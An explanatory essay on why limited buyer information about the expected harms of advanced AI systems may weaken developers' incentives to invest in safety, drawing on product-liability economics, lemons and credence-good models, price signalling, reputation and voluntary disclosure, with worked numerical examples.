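# Limited public information about the expected harms of advanced AI systems

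## Expected harm, and how informed buyers could reward safety

Individuals subscribe to advanced AI systems, companies build them into their own services, and public bodies buy them for administrative work. Buyers can look up the price, speed and standard test scores of any frontier system (one among the most capable of its time, with the products built on it), but it is much harder to find out how much harm to expect from it. Buyers who cannot tell a dangerous system from a safe one have no reason to pay more for the safe one, which gives developers one less reason to spend money on safety.

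This form of the argument comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI. The paper asks why AI companies might invest too little in safety, and its two-paragraph section 1.4.1 gives limited consumer information as one possible reason. "Consumers" here includes individuals, private companies and public institutions. Some will know more than others, but Askell and colleagues expect their information about expected harm to be "quite limited on average". People outside the developer cannot easily judge a complex machine-learning model, just as airline passengers cannot judge aviation software. Neural networks are even harder to judge because specialists themselves struggle to explain the networks' decisions. Buyers who cannot assess the risk cannot adjust what they are willing to pay, and they are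 less able to identify and put pressure on companies that invest too little in safety.

Buyers could instead wait and count failures after release. Askell and colleagues object that people get hurt in the meantime, and that some failures may be irreversible or catastrophic. They think such failures will become more likely as people rely on more capable systems in more areas of life. Their argument is based on reasoning and older economics rather than a survey of buyers, and it predates the chatbots now in general use.

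### Expected harm

Expected harm per unit of use is the probability of each possible harm times its severity, added up over all possible harms. Suppose a licence for an AI system that drafts contracts carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that costs $10,000 and a 1 in 50 chance of a nuisance that costs $100. The expected harm is $10 plus $2, or $12 per licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines risk more loosely, as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Economists combine them by multiplying and adding, which gives a dollar figure that a buyer can compare with the price. This method treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion dollars as equal to a certain loss of $1,000, though many people would not.

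Some of the harm falls on the buyer and some on third parties, who neither bought nor sold the system. A company that buys contract software loses its own money when the software makes a mistake. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, somebody uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, and the harm falls on that person. Askell and colleagues mention that biases in risk-assessment tools for criminal defendants awaiting trial are more likely to hurt the defendants than the institutions that buy the tools. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, make the same distinction for ordinary products, between a firm's customers and strangers such as fishermen after an oil spill. Customers can punish the firm by shopping elsewhere, but the fishermen can't because they weren't buying anything from it.

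### Market discipline

Market discipline is the pressure on a developer to be safe that comes from buyers paying less for a dangerous product or no longer buying it. It requires buyers to learn of the risk and act on it, and the developer to feel the loss. All three happened after seven people died in 1982 from contaminated Tylenol capsules. Polinsky and Shavell report that the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Buyers can also reward safety. Cirrus Design became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft in large part because it fitted parachutes that lower the whole plane to the ground.

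Buyers' pressure on developers to improve safety can fail at any step. Polinsky and Shavell expect buyers to notice and react less when losses are small, rare, hard to trace to the product, delayed by years or concealed. A buyer who knows the danger may still stay because switching suppliers would cost too much. And a developer may hardly notice losing a few careful customers if the rest remain.

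### What a producer does when buyers know the risk

Economists worked out how informed buyers would affect product safety long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Daughety and Reinganum (2010) survey this literature in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, starting from an idealised market. A firm chooses a level of care, x, meaning whatever it spends or gives up to make the product safer. As care rises, the expected harm from each unit, h(x), falls and the cost of producing it, c(x), rises.

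The model needs four assumptions:

- Buyers can observe the firm's care before they buy, and a court can verify it afterwards.
- Before the sale, the firm and the buyer are either fully informed or equally uninformed about the probability and size of the harm.
- The firm learns nothing in private between the sale and the accident.
- The cost of care is proportional to the number of units produced.

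Daughety and Reinganum also assume that both sides are risk-neutral, valuing a gamble at its average outcome, and leave out harm to third parties.

Now suppose the firm is not legally liable when its product injures a buyer. If a unit would be worth V to a buyer in a world without accidents, an informed buyer will pay at most V − h(x) for it, where h(x) is the expected harm when the firm takes care x. Making the unit costs c(x), so the firm can keep at most V − h(x) − c(x). Because V does not depend on care, the firm earns most by choosing the x that minimises h(x) + c(x). The firm bears the whole expected cost of accidents through the lower price, even though it never compensates victims.

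Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, reaches the same result using what he calls the full price, which is the purchase price plus the injury costs the buyer expects to suffer later. Informed buyers compare full prices. If a seller can remove two dollars of expected injury costs by spending one dollar on safety, it profits by doing so, because it can raise its price by more than a dollar and still offer a lower full price. It keeps spending until the last dollar spent on safety reduces expected injury costs by just one dollar.

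Informed buyers can reward safety even when a seller has no competitors. Daughety and Reinganum find that a monopolist and a perfectly competitive firm choose the same level of care, although the monopolist sells fewer units. Geistfeld explains why market power does not lead a firm to skimp on safety. A monopolist that wants more money from its customers can raise its price. If it cuts a dollar of worthwhile safety spending, the expected cost of injuries rises by more than a dollar, informed buyers reduce what they will pay by that amount, and the monopolist ends up worse off.

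Liability adds little here either. Under strict liability, the producer pays for the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless. Buyers then stop deducting the harm from the price they will pay and the firm adds it to its costs, so the total is unchanged except for litigation costs. Those costs give the firm a reason to take somewhat more care, but they also make every unit more expensive, and Daughety and Reinganum conclude that in the idealised market society does better with no liability at all. The rest of their survey relaxes the assumptions behind this conclusion one at a time. For instance, if buyers cannot observe care, a firm without liability supplies only the minimum level of care.

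Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the benchmark with a chainsaw safety guard that costs $25 and reduces accident losses by $100. Buyers who understand this will pay $25 more for a saw with the guard, so the manufacturer will fit it without a court or regulator requiring it. They add that real consumers are not perfectly informed, so market incentives will generally produce less safety than would be best.

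### The licence example

The developer of the invented licence above faces the same choice, but can take no care, medium care or high care. The $12 of expected harm is for the version with no care. All figures are in dollars per licence.

| Level of care | Production cost | Expected harm to the buyer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Medium | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| High | 19 | 2 | 21 |

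Moving from no care to medium care costs $3 and prevents $8 of expected harm, while moving from medium to high care costs another $6 and prevents only $2. Medium care therefore has the lowest total of production cost and expected harm, at $17, compared with $22 for no care and $21 for high care. An informed buyer who would value a risk-free licence at $30 will pay at most $18 for the version with no care, $26 for medium care and $28 for high care. After production costs, the developer can earn $8, $13 or $9 respectively, so it does best by choosing medium care. If competition pushes the price down to cost, the buyer gains those amounts instead and also chooses medium care.

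So informed buyers get the licence whose safety is worth its cost to them, not the safest one the developer could make. They accept $4 of expected harm because removing half of it would cost $6. The harm column includes only buyers' losses, and harm to anyone else would not change the developer's choice.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this reasoning to how companies buy AI. It considers one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies, and a chatbot harms an agency's reputation by giving a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. By assumption, the provider loses no reputation and owes no damages. It still has a reason to make the language model safer, because a safer model saves the agencies money and the provider can bargain for part of that saving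 in its access fee. Because the provider gets only part of the saving, it may invest less in safety than the industry as a whole would like to pay for.

Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors that decline predictably with more safety training, and excludes catastrophic risks. In the model, every firm also knows the formula that connects safety spending to accidents. The mechanism is therefore plausible for a travel agency with a faulty chatbot, but it assumes buyers already have knowledge that Askell and colleagues doubt they have.

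### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

Buyers can lack the figures in the harm column for quite different reasons, and what would help depends on the reason.

Buyers may know less than developers. The developer of the licence knows whether it carries $12 of expected harm or $4, but the buyer sees the same sales page either way. Section 1.4.1 covers this information asymmetry. According to Bengio and colleagues, a developer knows which data it used for training, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal evaluations, but keeps much of this private. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment on people in a similar position, who had to decide how far to rely on AI systems whose quality they could not see. Some of the systems were "lemons", the economist's word for bad goods that look like good ones. Participants used AI too little when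 lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and even partial disclosure helped them avoid the bad systems. The experiment concerned how well the systems worked, so it bears on expected harm only by analogy.

Buyers may also misjudge a risk even when the developer's care is visible and the figures are public. Geistfeld shows that the seller then chooses its level of care to suit the buyers' estimate. If buyers of the licence believe that every harm is a quarter of its true size, the sums they compare are 13, 14 and 19.50, and the developer does best with no care. If they believe it is four times its true size, the sums are 58, 29 and 27, and they get high care, which costs more than it is worth. Misjudgement can therefore produce too much safety as well as too little. Legal scholars who have read the psychological research disagree about which error is more common. Geistfeld sides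 with those who say that people underestimate most product risks, since accidents are rare and people learn not to worry when they use a product without incident. But he reports that both sides agree that people overestimate a risk once somebody draws their attention to it.

Finally, perhaps nobody knows how much harm to expect. Askell and colleagues warn that measuring safety may prove extremely difficult even for people who understand the technical details, and that an overconfident developer may unintentionally underinvest in it. Seven years later, Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists still cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Daughety and Reinganum's benchmark can still hold when the firm and the buyer are equally uninformed, provided that they can form the same expectation of how much harm a given level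 of care will prevent. The price then rewards care according to that expectation, so the outcome depends on how accurate the expectation is.

Developers can fix an information asymmetry by disclosing what they know. Buyers who misread public figures need clearer figures or better advice, and where no figures exist, someone has to do the research first. Bengio and colleagues point out that the asymmetry would remain even if scientists closed the gaps in their understanding. If a developer published every internal test, its buyers would know as much as it does, but both might still be guessing how often the system will fail in use.

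## The view that safety buyers cannot see goes unrewarded

In the licence example, medium care was the developer's most profitable choice because buyers could see, before paying, how much care it had taken. If they can't see this, the price depends on how much care they think the developer took, so taking extra care costs the developer money without raising the price.

### When care is hidden

Daughety and Reinganum derive this result by changing one assumption of their idealised market, so that buyers can no longer observe care above some minimum level and a court cannot establish it afterwards. If the firm takes care x and buyers guess x̂, a buyer who would value a harmless unit at V pays at most V − h(x̂), and a firm without liability keeps V − h(x̂) − c(x). The firm controls only x, which affects its production cost c(x) but no longer affects the price, so it earns most by taking the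 minimum level of care, where production is cheapest.

Buyers can follow the same reasoning, so they correctly expect the minimum level of care and pay accordingly. If they expected more, a firm would take the higher price and still supply the minimum, so that expectation could not last.

In the licence example, a harmless licence is worth $30 to the buyer. The table shows the developer's profit per licence, in dollars, for each combination of the level of care buyers expect and the level the developer takes.

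| Buyers expect | Price | Profit with no care | Profit with medium care | Profit with high care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No care | 18 | 8 | 5 | −1 |
| Medium care | 26 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| High care | 28 | 18 | 15 | 9 |

Whatever level of care buyers expect, the developer earns the most by taking none. Buyers are therefore right only if they expect no care, as in the first row, so the developer sells the careless version for $18 and earns $8. When buyers could see how much care the developer took, it sold the medium-care version for $26 and earned $13.

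These buyers pay $18 for something worth $18 to them, so they are not cheated. The developer loses $5 a licence because it cannot prove that it would take more care. (If competition held prices down to cost, the buyers would lose the $5 instead.) Promising medium care in the contract would not help, since no court could check whether the developer had kept its promise. Daughety and Reinganum point out that even when a product's blueprints survive, they don't show how carefully the firm carried out the design.

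The minimum need not be zero, because it includes any care that buyers and courts can see. By this reasoning, an AI developer would still pay for precautions its customers notice, such as refusing plainly dangerous requests, but would spend less on testing they never hear about. The result also assumes that a firm cares only about profit. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption for most of their paper, but they call it a kind of worst case and do not find it plausible, since the people who run and staff AI companies also care about how their products affect others. If they are right, developers will take more than the minimum care, but the extra spending will reduce their profits.

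Strict liability would restore the incentive even though care stays hidden, because the court only has to establish that the product caused harm. If the developer paid for all harm and all legal costs, it would again choose the level of care that minimises the total cost. Daughety and Reinganum note that the firm may prefer this arrangement. The developer in the licence example would prefer it if the two sides' combined expected legal costs at medium care were less than $5 a licence.

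### Lemons, and buyers who misjudge the risk

Daughety and Reinganum describe the hidden-care result as a version of Akerlof's (1970) argument in *The Market for "Lemons"*, the best-known argument about goods whose quality buyers cannot see. Akerlof imagined a used-car market in which owners know how good their cars are and buyers know only the average. Good and bad cars must then sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls and buyers offer even less.

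In his numerical example, the process destroys the whole market. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each car is worth its quality to its owner, and buyers value every car at one and a half times as much. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars with a quality of 1 or less. These have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to buyers, so nobody buys. The same happens at any other price, because the cars on offer are worth on average at most three-quarters of the price to buyers. No cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

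Akerlof's car owners take the quality of their cars as given, whereas an AI developer decides how safe its product will be. But Akerlof also describes an incentive that applies to producers. When buyers judge a group of sellers by its average, most of the return on one seller's good quality goes to the rest of the group. Suppose that ten developers of equal size sell the contract-drafting licence, and that buyers know the average expected harm but can't tell the developers apart. One developer moves from no care to medium care, which costs it $3 a licence and prevents $8 of harm. The average harm falls by 80 cents, so all ten can charge 80 cents more. The careful developer is left $2.20 a licence worse off, while its nine competitors each gain 80 cents a licence.

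Buyers who can see how much care a firm takes may still misjudge the risk. According to Daughety and Reinganum, Spence (1977) showed that a competitive market without liability produces the wrong level of care whether buyers overestimate or underestimate the risk. Miceli, Segerson and Wang (2013), in *Products Liability When Consumers Vary in Their Susceptibility to Harm*, model buyers who see how much the firm spends on safety but perceive only a fraction of the true probability of an accident. If buyers perceive no risk, the firm spends nothing on safety. Too many people also buy the product, because they underestimate its danger.

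In the licence example, buyers' misjudgement of the harm has to be fairly large to change the outcome. Medium care remains the developer's best choice as long as buyers perceive between three-eighths and three times the true harm. It does more damage when buyers cannot see the level of care, because the developer then takes none, even if every buyer knows exactly how much harm each version would cause.

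Miceli and colleagues agree with the earlier literature that strict liability corrects the effects of misjudgement if every buyer would suffer the same harm. But they find a drawback when some buyers know they are more vulnerable than others. Because these buyers expect full compensation, they buy the product even though it is especially likely to hurt them.

### Why using an AI system may not reveal how safe it is

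The car owners in Akerlof's example eventually find out the quality of what they bought. He also observes that a brand name lets customers retaliate by not buying the brand again if it disappoints them. Economists call products that buyers can judge after using them experience goods, and products that buyers cannot judge even then credence goods.

In *AI as a Credence Good*, a March 2026 preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, Zhang, Li and Bao trace this idea to Darby and Karni (1973) and argue that many uses of AI fit it. A fluent answer may contain invented citations, a program may fail only in unusual cases, and a layperson may find wrong medical advice persuasive. Users who do discover a mistake may already have acted on it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) in which people could still see algorithmic advice as a credence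 good after using it repeatedly.

Their paper is about reliability, which is easier to judge than safety against rare accidents. A suspicious reader can look up a citation. But if a licence carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10,000 error, 999 out of 1,000 buyers never see the error, and their experience is the same as with a version that could not make it.

Buyers can easily see some failures. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice will probably hear about it from an angry customer, and can then switch suppliers. For common, visible mistakes like this, an AI system is closer to an experience good, a product whose quality buyers learn by using it. The argument that unseen safety goes unrewarded is strongest for failures that are rare, delayed or hard to trace back to the system.

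A buyer can see whether a chainsaw has a guard, but no comparable safety feature is visible in a neural network. Testing the network from the outside before relying on it covers only a tiny part of what it might do. Askell and colleagues note that these systems accept such varied inputs that listing every possible input and output is typically infeasible. If a language model reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible requests exactly 20 pieces long. Testers therefore have to try a sample, and the results show how the system behaves on similar requests.

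### How long buyers would have to wait

Askell and colleagues objected to waiting for accidents because people get hurt in the meantime. Buyers would also have to wait a long time before they could learn much from an absence of accidents.

Suppose each trial of a system independently has the same probability p of an accident. The chance of n trials without an accident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, an accident-free record rules out any p for which this chance is less than 5%. The largest p not ruled out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, this largest p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

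A deployment-year is one customer's installation running for a year. To show that an accident happens less than once in 100 deployment-years, buyers need 299 deployment-years without one. A company with ten installations would have to wait about 30 years. Even then, it would know only that the rate was probably below 1 in 100. The true rate could be 1 in 200 or 1 in a million.

Customers who pool their records can accumulate 300 deployment-years much sooner. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the median time a model spends in the lead at about seven weeks. About 2,200 installations, all running from the first day, would reach 300 deployment-years in that time. A popular system may have far more customers than that, so if somebody collected the reports, buyers could learn about moderately rare accidents while the model was still the best available.

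For rarer accidents, pooling isn't enough. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in a million deployment-years takes about three million deployment-years without one, or more than 22 million installations running for seven weeks. With a million installations, a one-in-a-million rate still means one disaster a year on average.

The calculation also assumes that customers recognise every accident when it happens, which is doubtful for a credence good. Installations of the same model are not independent trials either, because they share the same flaws. A new situation or a newly discovered attack could make thousands fail together, so 300 accident-free deployment-years of similar work under similar conditions are much weaker evidence than 300 independent trials.

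A cautious buyer can stay with an older model that has a track record, but must then do without the newer model's abilities. A buyer who upgrades has to start a new record, unless they have reason to think the new model fails in the same ways as the old one and no more often.

### A market that settles for the less reliable model

Zhang and colleagues ask what happens if an outside body can certify that a model is reliable but only some customers understand the certificate. They consider two firms that each choose between a low-quality AI model and a more reliable one, then compete on price. The reliable model is slower, costs more to run and has a fixed development cost. Its maker can pay for certification, which they assume is always truthful.

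Let v be the value of the extra reliability to a user, ℓ the loss from slower service, and λ the share of users who understand the certificate. Every user notices the slower speed, but only those who understand the certificate take the extra reliability into account when choosing. The reliable model's average perceived advantage is therefore λv − ℓ, while its real advantage to each user is v − ℓ.

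With invented figures of v = 10 and ℓ = 2, in dollars per user, the reliable model's real advantage is 8. If one user in ten understands the certificate (λ = 0.1), the perceived advantage is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, and the reliable model looks worse to the average customer. If half of them understand it, the perceived advantage is +3. The two models look equally good when λ is 0.2, but the reliable one also costs more to run, so it needs a higher λ to win more than half the market. Spending more on certification raises λ, but each further increase costs more than the last.

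This can lead to what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap. Both firms offer the low-quality model and neither gains by switching, although users and firms together would be better off if one firm switched. The table gives an example with two more invented numbers. The reliable model costs $1 more per user to run, and users are attached enough to their usual provider that each firm earns $2.50 per user in the market when both offer low quality. To keep the example short, it holds λ fixed and leaves out the cost of certification. Development costs are in dollars per user in the market.

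| Share who understand (λ) | Perceived advantage | Reliable firm's market share | Highest development cost at which a firm would build it | Highest development cost at which it benefits users and firms overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 43% | none | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 57% | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 73% | 2.9 | 4.9 |

When one user in ten understands the certificate, a firm would not build the reliable model even if developing it were free. The model would cost more to run, yet the firm would have to charge $5.33 while its competitor charged $5.67, and its profit would fall from $2.50 to about $1.88. The market is in the trap whenever the development cost lies between the last two columns. At a development cost of $2, for instance, no firm builds the reliable model when half the users understand the certificate, but one does when all of them do.

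Zhang and colleagues blame the trap on customers' limited understanding. The example partly supports this, because a firm is willing to spend more when more customers understand. But a gap of about $2 remains even when everybody understands, because price competition passes some of the value of reliability to users, and the firm that paid for the development cannot collect it.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that customers who don't understand the certificate give reliability no weight and never wonder why only one firm has a certificate. In Daughety and Reinganum's analysis, buyers are much shrewder, but care they cannot see still goes unrewarded, so the general argument does not need naive customers. The conclusion also depends on the reliable model being slower. If it were equally fast, its perceived advantage would be positive as soon as anyone understood the certificate,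 though it might still be too small to cover the extra costs.

The model is less useful for analyzing catastrophes, because it counts only the benefits to users, and much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the market. But Zhang and colleagues find that liability makes the low-quality outcome harder to sustain, because it raises the cost of selling an unreliable AI model whether or not customers understand it.

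### Whether a high price can signal safety

Buyers who can't see safety may still be able to infer it from the price. Daughety and Reinganum (1995), in *Product Safety*, analyse a monopolist whose research determines how safe its product is. Only the firm knows how safe it is, so buyers try to work it out from the price.

A high price can convince buyers that a product is safe because it reduces sales. If a safer product costs more to make, the maker of a dangerous one earns more per unit at the same price, and so loses more from each missed sale. The maker of the safe product can then set a price so high that the maker of the dangerous one would rather charge less and reveal the danger than match it.

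Showing this requires one change to the licence example, in which every buyer has so far valued a harmless licence at $30. Suppose instead that 600 potential buyers have valuations spread evenly from $0 to $60, and each buys if their valuation is at least the licence's price plus its expected harm. If buyers could see safety, a developer would charge $29 for the careless version, sell 190 licences and earn $3,610. With medium care, it would charge $34.50, sell 215 and earn about $4,620.

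If buyers can't see safety, the careful developer can raise its price to $46. Buyers who take this as a sign of medium care buy 100 licences, and the developer earns $3,300. A careless developer charging the same price would also sell 100, at a production cost of $10 instead of $13, and earn $3,600. That is $10 less than it makes by charging $29, so it has no reason to imitate the careful developer. The careful developer could charge less and let buyers assume it is careless, but it would then earn at most about $3,060. The high price is therefore a credible signal, and buyers can correctly infer the developer's level of care from it.

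The careful developer has given up more than half of its sales to prove its product safer, and it still earns $310 less than a careless one. In the working paper that preceded the article, Daughety and Reinganum (1992) show that riskier products earn higher profits in the model whenever the firm's liability for an accident is smaller than what it saves by making a riskier product. A firm may even continue its research because the product it has developed is too safe, and therefore too expensive, to be worth selling. So a high price can inform buyers without giving the developer any reason to take care.

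If liability is greater than the saving, a firm can signal that its product is safe by charging a low price. A low price means more sales and therefore more possible claims, which the maker of a dangerous product could not afford. Safer products then earn more, but most of the incentive to make them comes from legal liability.

Either signal works only if the full cost of a unit, including expected liability, varies with safety. Daughety and Reinganum find that if it does not, no set of prices can reveal which product is safe, because a careless firm can copy any price that suits a careful one. This is a serious problem for AI because several of the safety costs that Askell and colleagues list, such as preparing data, testing the system and researching its effects, come largely before release and do not grow with each additional customer. A developer that skipped them would have the same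 cost per use as one that didn't. Other precautions, such as having a second model check each answer, raise the cost of every use, and a high price could in principle signal those.

Even then, buyers would have to know why the price was high. In the 1995 model, the only thing they don't know is how safe the product is. An AI company may charge more because its system is more capable, uses more computing power or is hard for customers to leave, and customers cannot tell from the price whether it reflects one of these or safety. *Everybody Out of the Pool*, a later article on product liability and competition, cites models of simpler markets in which price alone may not be enough and firms also use advertising or warranties.

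Kihlstrom and Riordan (1984) found that advertising can signal quality when a better product costs more to develop but not more to produce, as may be the case with AI. According to Daughety and Reinganum's summary, that finding covers cases in which buyers learn about quality from other people's use of the product. If other users can't judge an AI system's safety either, buyers can infer little about it from an expensive advertising campaign.

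A developer that could prove its product was safe might do better by telling buyers. Daughety and Reinganum (2015) add naive buyers to their theory and find that when these buyers assume the worst, signalling through price is less profitable for the safer firm, so it has a stronger reason to disclose voluntarily.

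## The view that reputation and voluntary disclosure are enough

Optimists expect reputation and voluntary disclosure to make safety profitable, even though buyers can't inspect a product or see how much care its developer takes. Buyers may still hear about a developer's accidents, and a developer that hurts its customers can lose them. A developer with a safe product can also publish the evidence, which makes competitors that publish nothing look worse.

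### What safety scares have cost sellers

Tylenol's market share collapsed in 1982, and Polinsky and Shavell list many other products that lost buyers after a safety scare.

| Product | What buyers learned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Odwalla natural juices | E. coli bacteria killed one person and made sixty ill | Sales fell 90% |
| Audi cars in the US | Reports of sudden acceleration | Sales fell 69% |
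| Suzuki Samurai | *Consumer Reports* called it unsafe to drive | Sales fell 63% |
| Firestone tyres | The company recalled them | Worldwide sales fell 50% |
| Perrier water in the UK | It contained benzene | Market share fell from 32% to 17% in a month |
| Gerber baby food | Bits of glass in jars of peaches | Market share fell from 72% to 52% |
| Mattel toys | The company recalled toys tainted with lead | Sales fell 19% |

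Investors react too. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi describes a study of 29 product liability lawsuits that he carried out with Joni Hersch. When a court made an award against a company, its share price fell relative to those of similar firms. Newspaper reports of pending lawsuits also lowered share prices, so companies began to lose market value over a dangerous product before any verdict.

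Sellers with a good safety record can charge more. Volvo has had one of the highest price premiums of any carmaker, which Polinsky and Shavell attribute to its crash-test results and safety features other manufacturers lacked. Carmakers also began fitting electronic stability control, which reduces skidding and rollovers, before US regulators required it in 2012, apparently because customers wanted it.

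These examples show that buyers can react strongly, but Polinsky and Shavell chose them to illustrate falling sales, so the examples don't show how many dangerous products kept their customers. Buyers can also react to mistaken beliefs. Audi's US sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to 22,943 in 1988, and a US study later attributed the sudden acceleration to driver error. Bottled water sells for hundreds of times the price of tap water partly because people think it is purer, and Polinsky and Shavell concede that buyers may be exaggerating the difference.

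Some of the lost customers come back. By the end of 1982, Tylenol had regained a 24% market share, after its maker switched to tamper-resistant packaging and gave out coupons for free Tylenol. If a seller can win back customers by fixing a problem, it has a good reason to fix it but less reason to prevent it.

### Why a product with a billion users might be safer

Polinsky and Shavell expect reputation to work best for widely sold products. A fault in a popular car or drug can affect tens of thousands of people, so journalists want to report it and regulators want to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that the ten largest US newspapers published about 2,800 articles on product safety in 2009. A fault in a space heater sold in small numbers by a local manufacturer would get a brief mention at most. Large companies also lose more when buyers turn against them, and they tend to have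 long time horizons and other products whose reputation could suffer.

In AI, this argument is strongest for the big chatbots. If a chatbot has a billion weekly users and seriously harms one in a million of them each week, it harms 1,000 people a week, and some of them will talk to a reporter or a lawyer. At the same rate, a specialised contract-drafting tool with 5,000 weekly users would harm someone about once every four years. So the problem of waiting for accidents, described in the previous section, is much less serious for the most popular products, as long as people recognise the accidents.

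The argument also relies on regulators. Polinsky and Shavell's main examples are cars, drugs and aircraft. The US road safety agency had an annual budget of more than $856 million, new drugs generally went through four phases of clinical trials, and federal investigators examined every civil aircraft accident. Newspapers covering these products could draw on official findings, but reporters covering a chatbot have less information unless somebody does comparable work.

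Polinsky and Shavell cite a study by George Priest, who found that the rapid growth of US product liability litigation in the 1970s and 1980s had no discernible effect on accident rates. They take this as suggestive evidence that liability adds little to the safety that markets and regulation already produce. But Priest's figures covered broad categories of accidents, many of which had nothing to do with defective products, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Even if liability did add little, the figures would not show how much of the existing safety came from buyers and how much from regulators.

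### When a good reputation is worth the cost

In the licence example, a developer charges $26 a licence if buyers trust it to take medium care. It earns $13 on each licence if it takes that care and $16 if it secretly takes none. If it sells 100,000 licences a year, it earns an extra $300,000 a year by secretly taking no care, until something goes wrong.

Suppose that carelessness raises the annual chance of a scandal by Δ, and that a scandal would cost the developer L in lost profits. Taking care is more profitable if Δ × L is greater than the $300,000 that carelessness would save. If a scandal costs one year's profit at medium care, $1.3 million, Δ must exceed 23 percentage points. If it costs five years' profit, $6.5 million, a Δ of about 5 points is enough. A developer that plans for the long term, or has other products to protect, will therefore take care even when a scandal is fairly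 unlikely.

Selling more licences does not by itself change this result, because a developer that sells a million would lose ten times as much in a scandal but also save ten times as much by being careless. Size matters when the cost of care is fixed. Suppose that testing before release costs $300,000 and the developer earns $13 on each licence. A developer with 10,000 sales a year earns $130,000, so the threat of losing a year's profit could never justify the tests. A developer with a million sales earns $13 million, so the tests are worthwhile if they cut the chance of a scandal by more than 2.3 percentage points. Many of the safety costs that Askell and colleagues list come before release, so Polinsky and Shavell's point about large sellers may apply better to AI than to chainsaws, where the maker must pay for an extra guard on every saw.

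The risk of a scandal gives a developer reason to spend more on safety only to the extent that care makes a scandal less likely. If the public is as likely to turn on a careful developer as on a careless one, neither has that reason, however ruinous a scandal would be. Audi, for example, lost most of its US sales over a fault that its cars may not have had.

### Harms that don't become scandals

Much of the harm a chatbot might do is small, rare, hard to trace, delayed or concealed, and Polinsky and Shavell themselves expect buyers to react less to such harm.

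Having many users makes rare harms more visible, but it does less to expose small ones. If a chatbot has a billion weekly users and a mistake wastes ten minutes for one in a hundred of them, the total is about 1.7 million hours a week, yet no one user loses enough time to make a news story. Some users will notice the mistake and try another chatbot, but those who never discover it have no reason to leave.

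Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to blame on a product. The press could link Odwalla's juice to a particular bacterium and to people who fell ill soon after drinking it, but if somebody becomes more isolated over two years of talking to a chatbot, there may be several other explanations. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the registration statement (S-1) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood", and warned that some of a model's capabilities may come to light only after release. Among a billion users, many will have a mental health crisis in any given week for unrelated reasons, so reporters would need careful comparisons to show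 that a chatbot had made such crises more common.

Viscusi is more optimistic about what buyers believe. He argues that people tend to overestimate small risks of death, and that most product risks are of this kind, so buyers may demand more safety than they need. But he makes an exception for hidden risks, such as the benzene in Perrier. British customers quickly stopped buying the water once they heard about the contamination, but until then they had put no pressure on the company to remove the benzene. When a risk is hidden, reputation puts pressure on the seller only after an outsider discovers the danger or the seller reveals it.

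### How disclosure can unravel

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) explain why a seller might have to reveal a danger that buyers haven't noticed. If other sellers prove that their products are safe, buyers will suspect that products without such proof are less safe. Economists call this process unraveling.

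Suppose four developers of equal size sell the contract-drafting licence, which would be worth $30 to a buyer if it were harmless. Their versions carry expected harms of $2, $4, $8 and $12 to the buyer. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it for free, but cannot lie about it. Buyers know the four figures but not which developer each belongs to. They pay a silent developer $30 minus the average expected harm of all the silent ones. In each round of the table, the safest developer that is still silent decides first whether to disclose.

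| Harms of the silent developers | Average harm | Price if silent | Price if the safest of them discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8, 12 | 6.50 | 23.50 | 28 |
| 4, 8, 12 | 8 | 22 | 26 |
| 8, 12 | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| 12 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

The developer with an expected harm of $2 gains $4.50 a licence by disclosing. That lowers the price the three silent developers can charge, so the developer at $4 discloses too, followed by the one at $8. The last developer has no reason to disclose, but buyers can still infer its harm because they know that only the most harmful product is left. Each product now sells for what it is worth, and a developer that reduces its expected harm by a dollar can charge a dollar more. Voluntary disclosure has restored the incentives of the informed market without a regulator.

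Now suppose that proving the figure costs $3 a licence. The developers at $2 and $4 still disclose, because disclosure gains them $4.50 and $4. The developer at $8 would gain only $2, so it stays silent along with the one at $12, and both charge $20. The worst product now sells for $2 more than it is worth, and the developer at $8 gets $2 less than it would if buyers knew the truth. The incentive to improve is also weaker, because the worst developer would have to cut its harm from $12 to below $7 before disclosure paid. If it cut its harm only to $8, it would stay silent and buyers would not notice the change.

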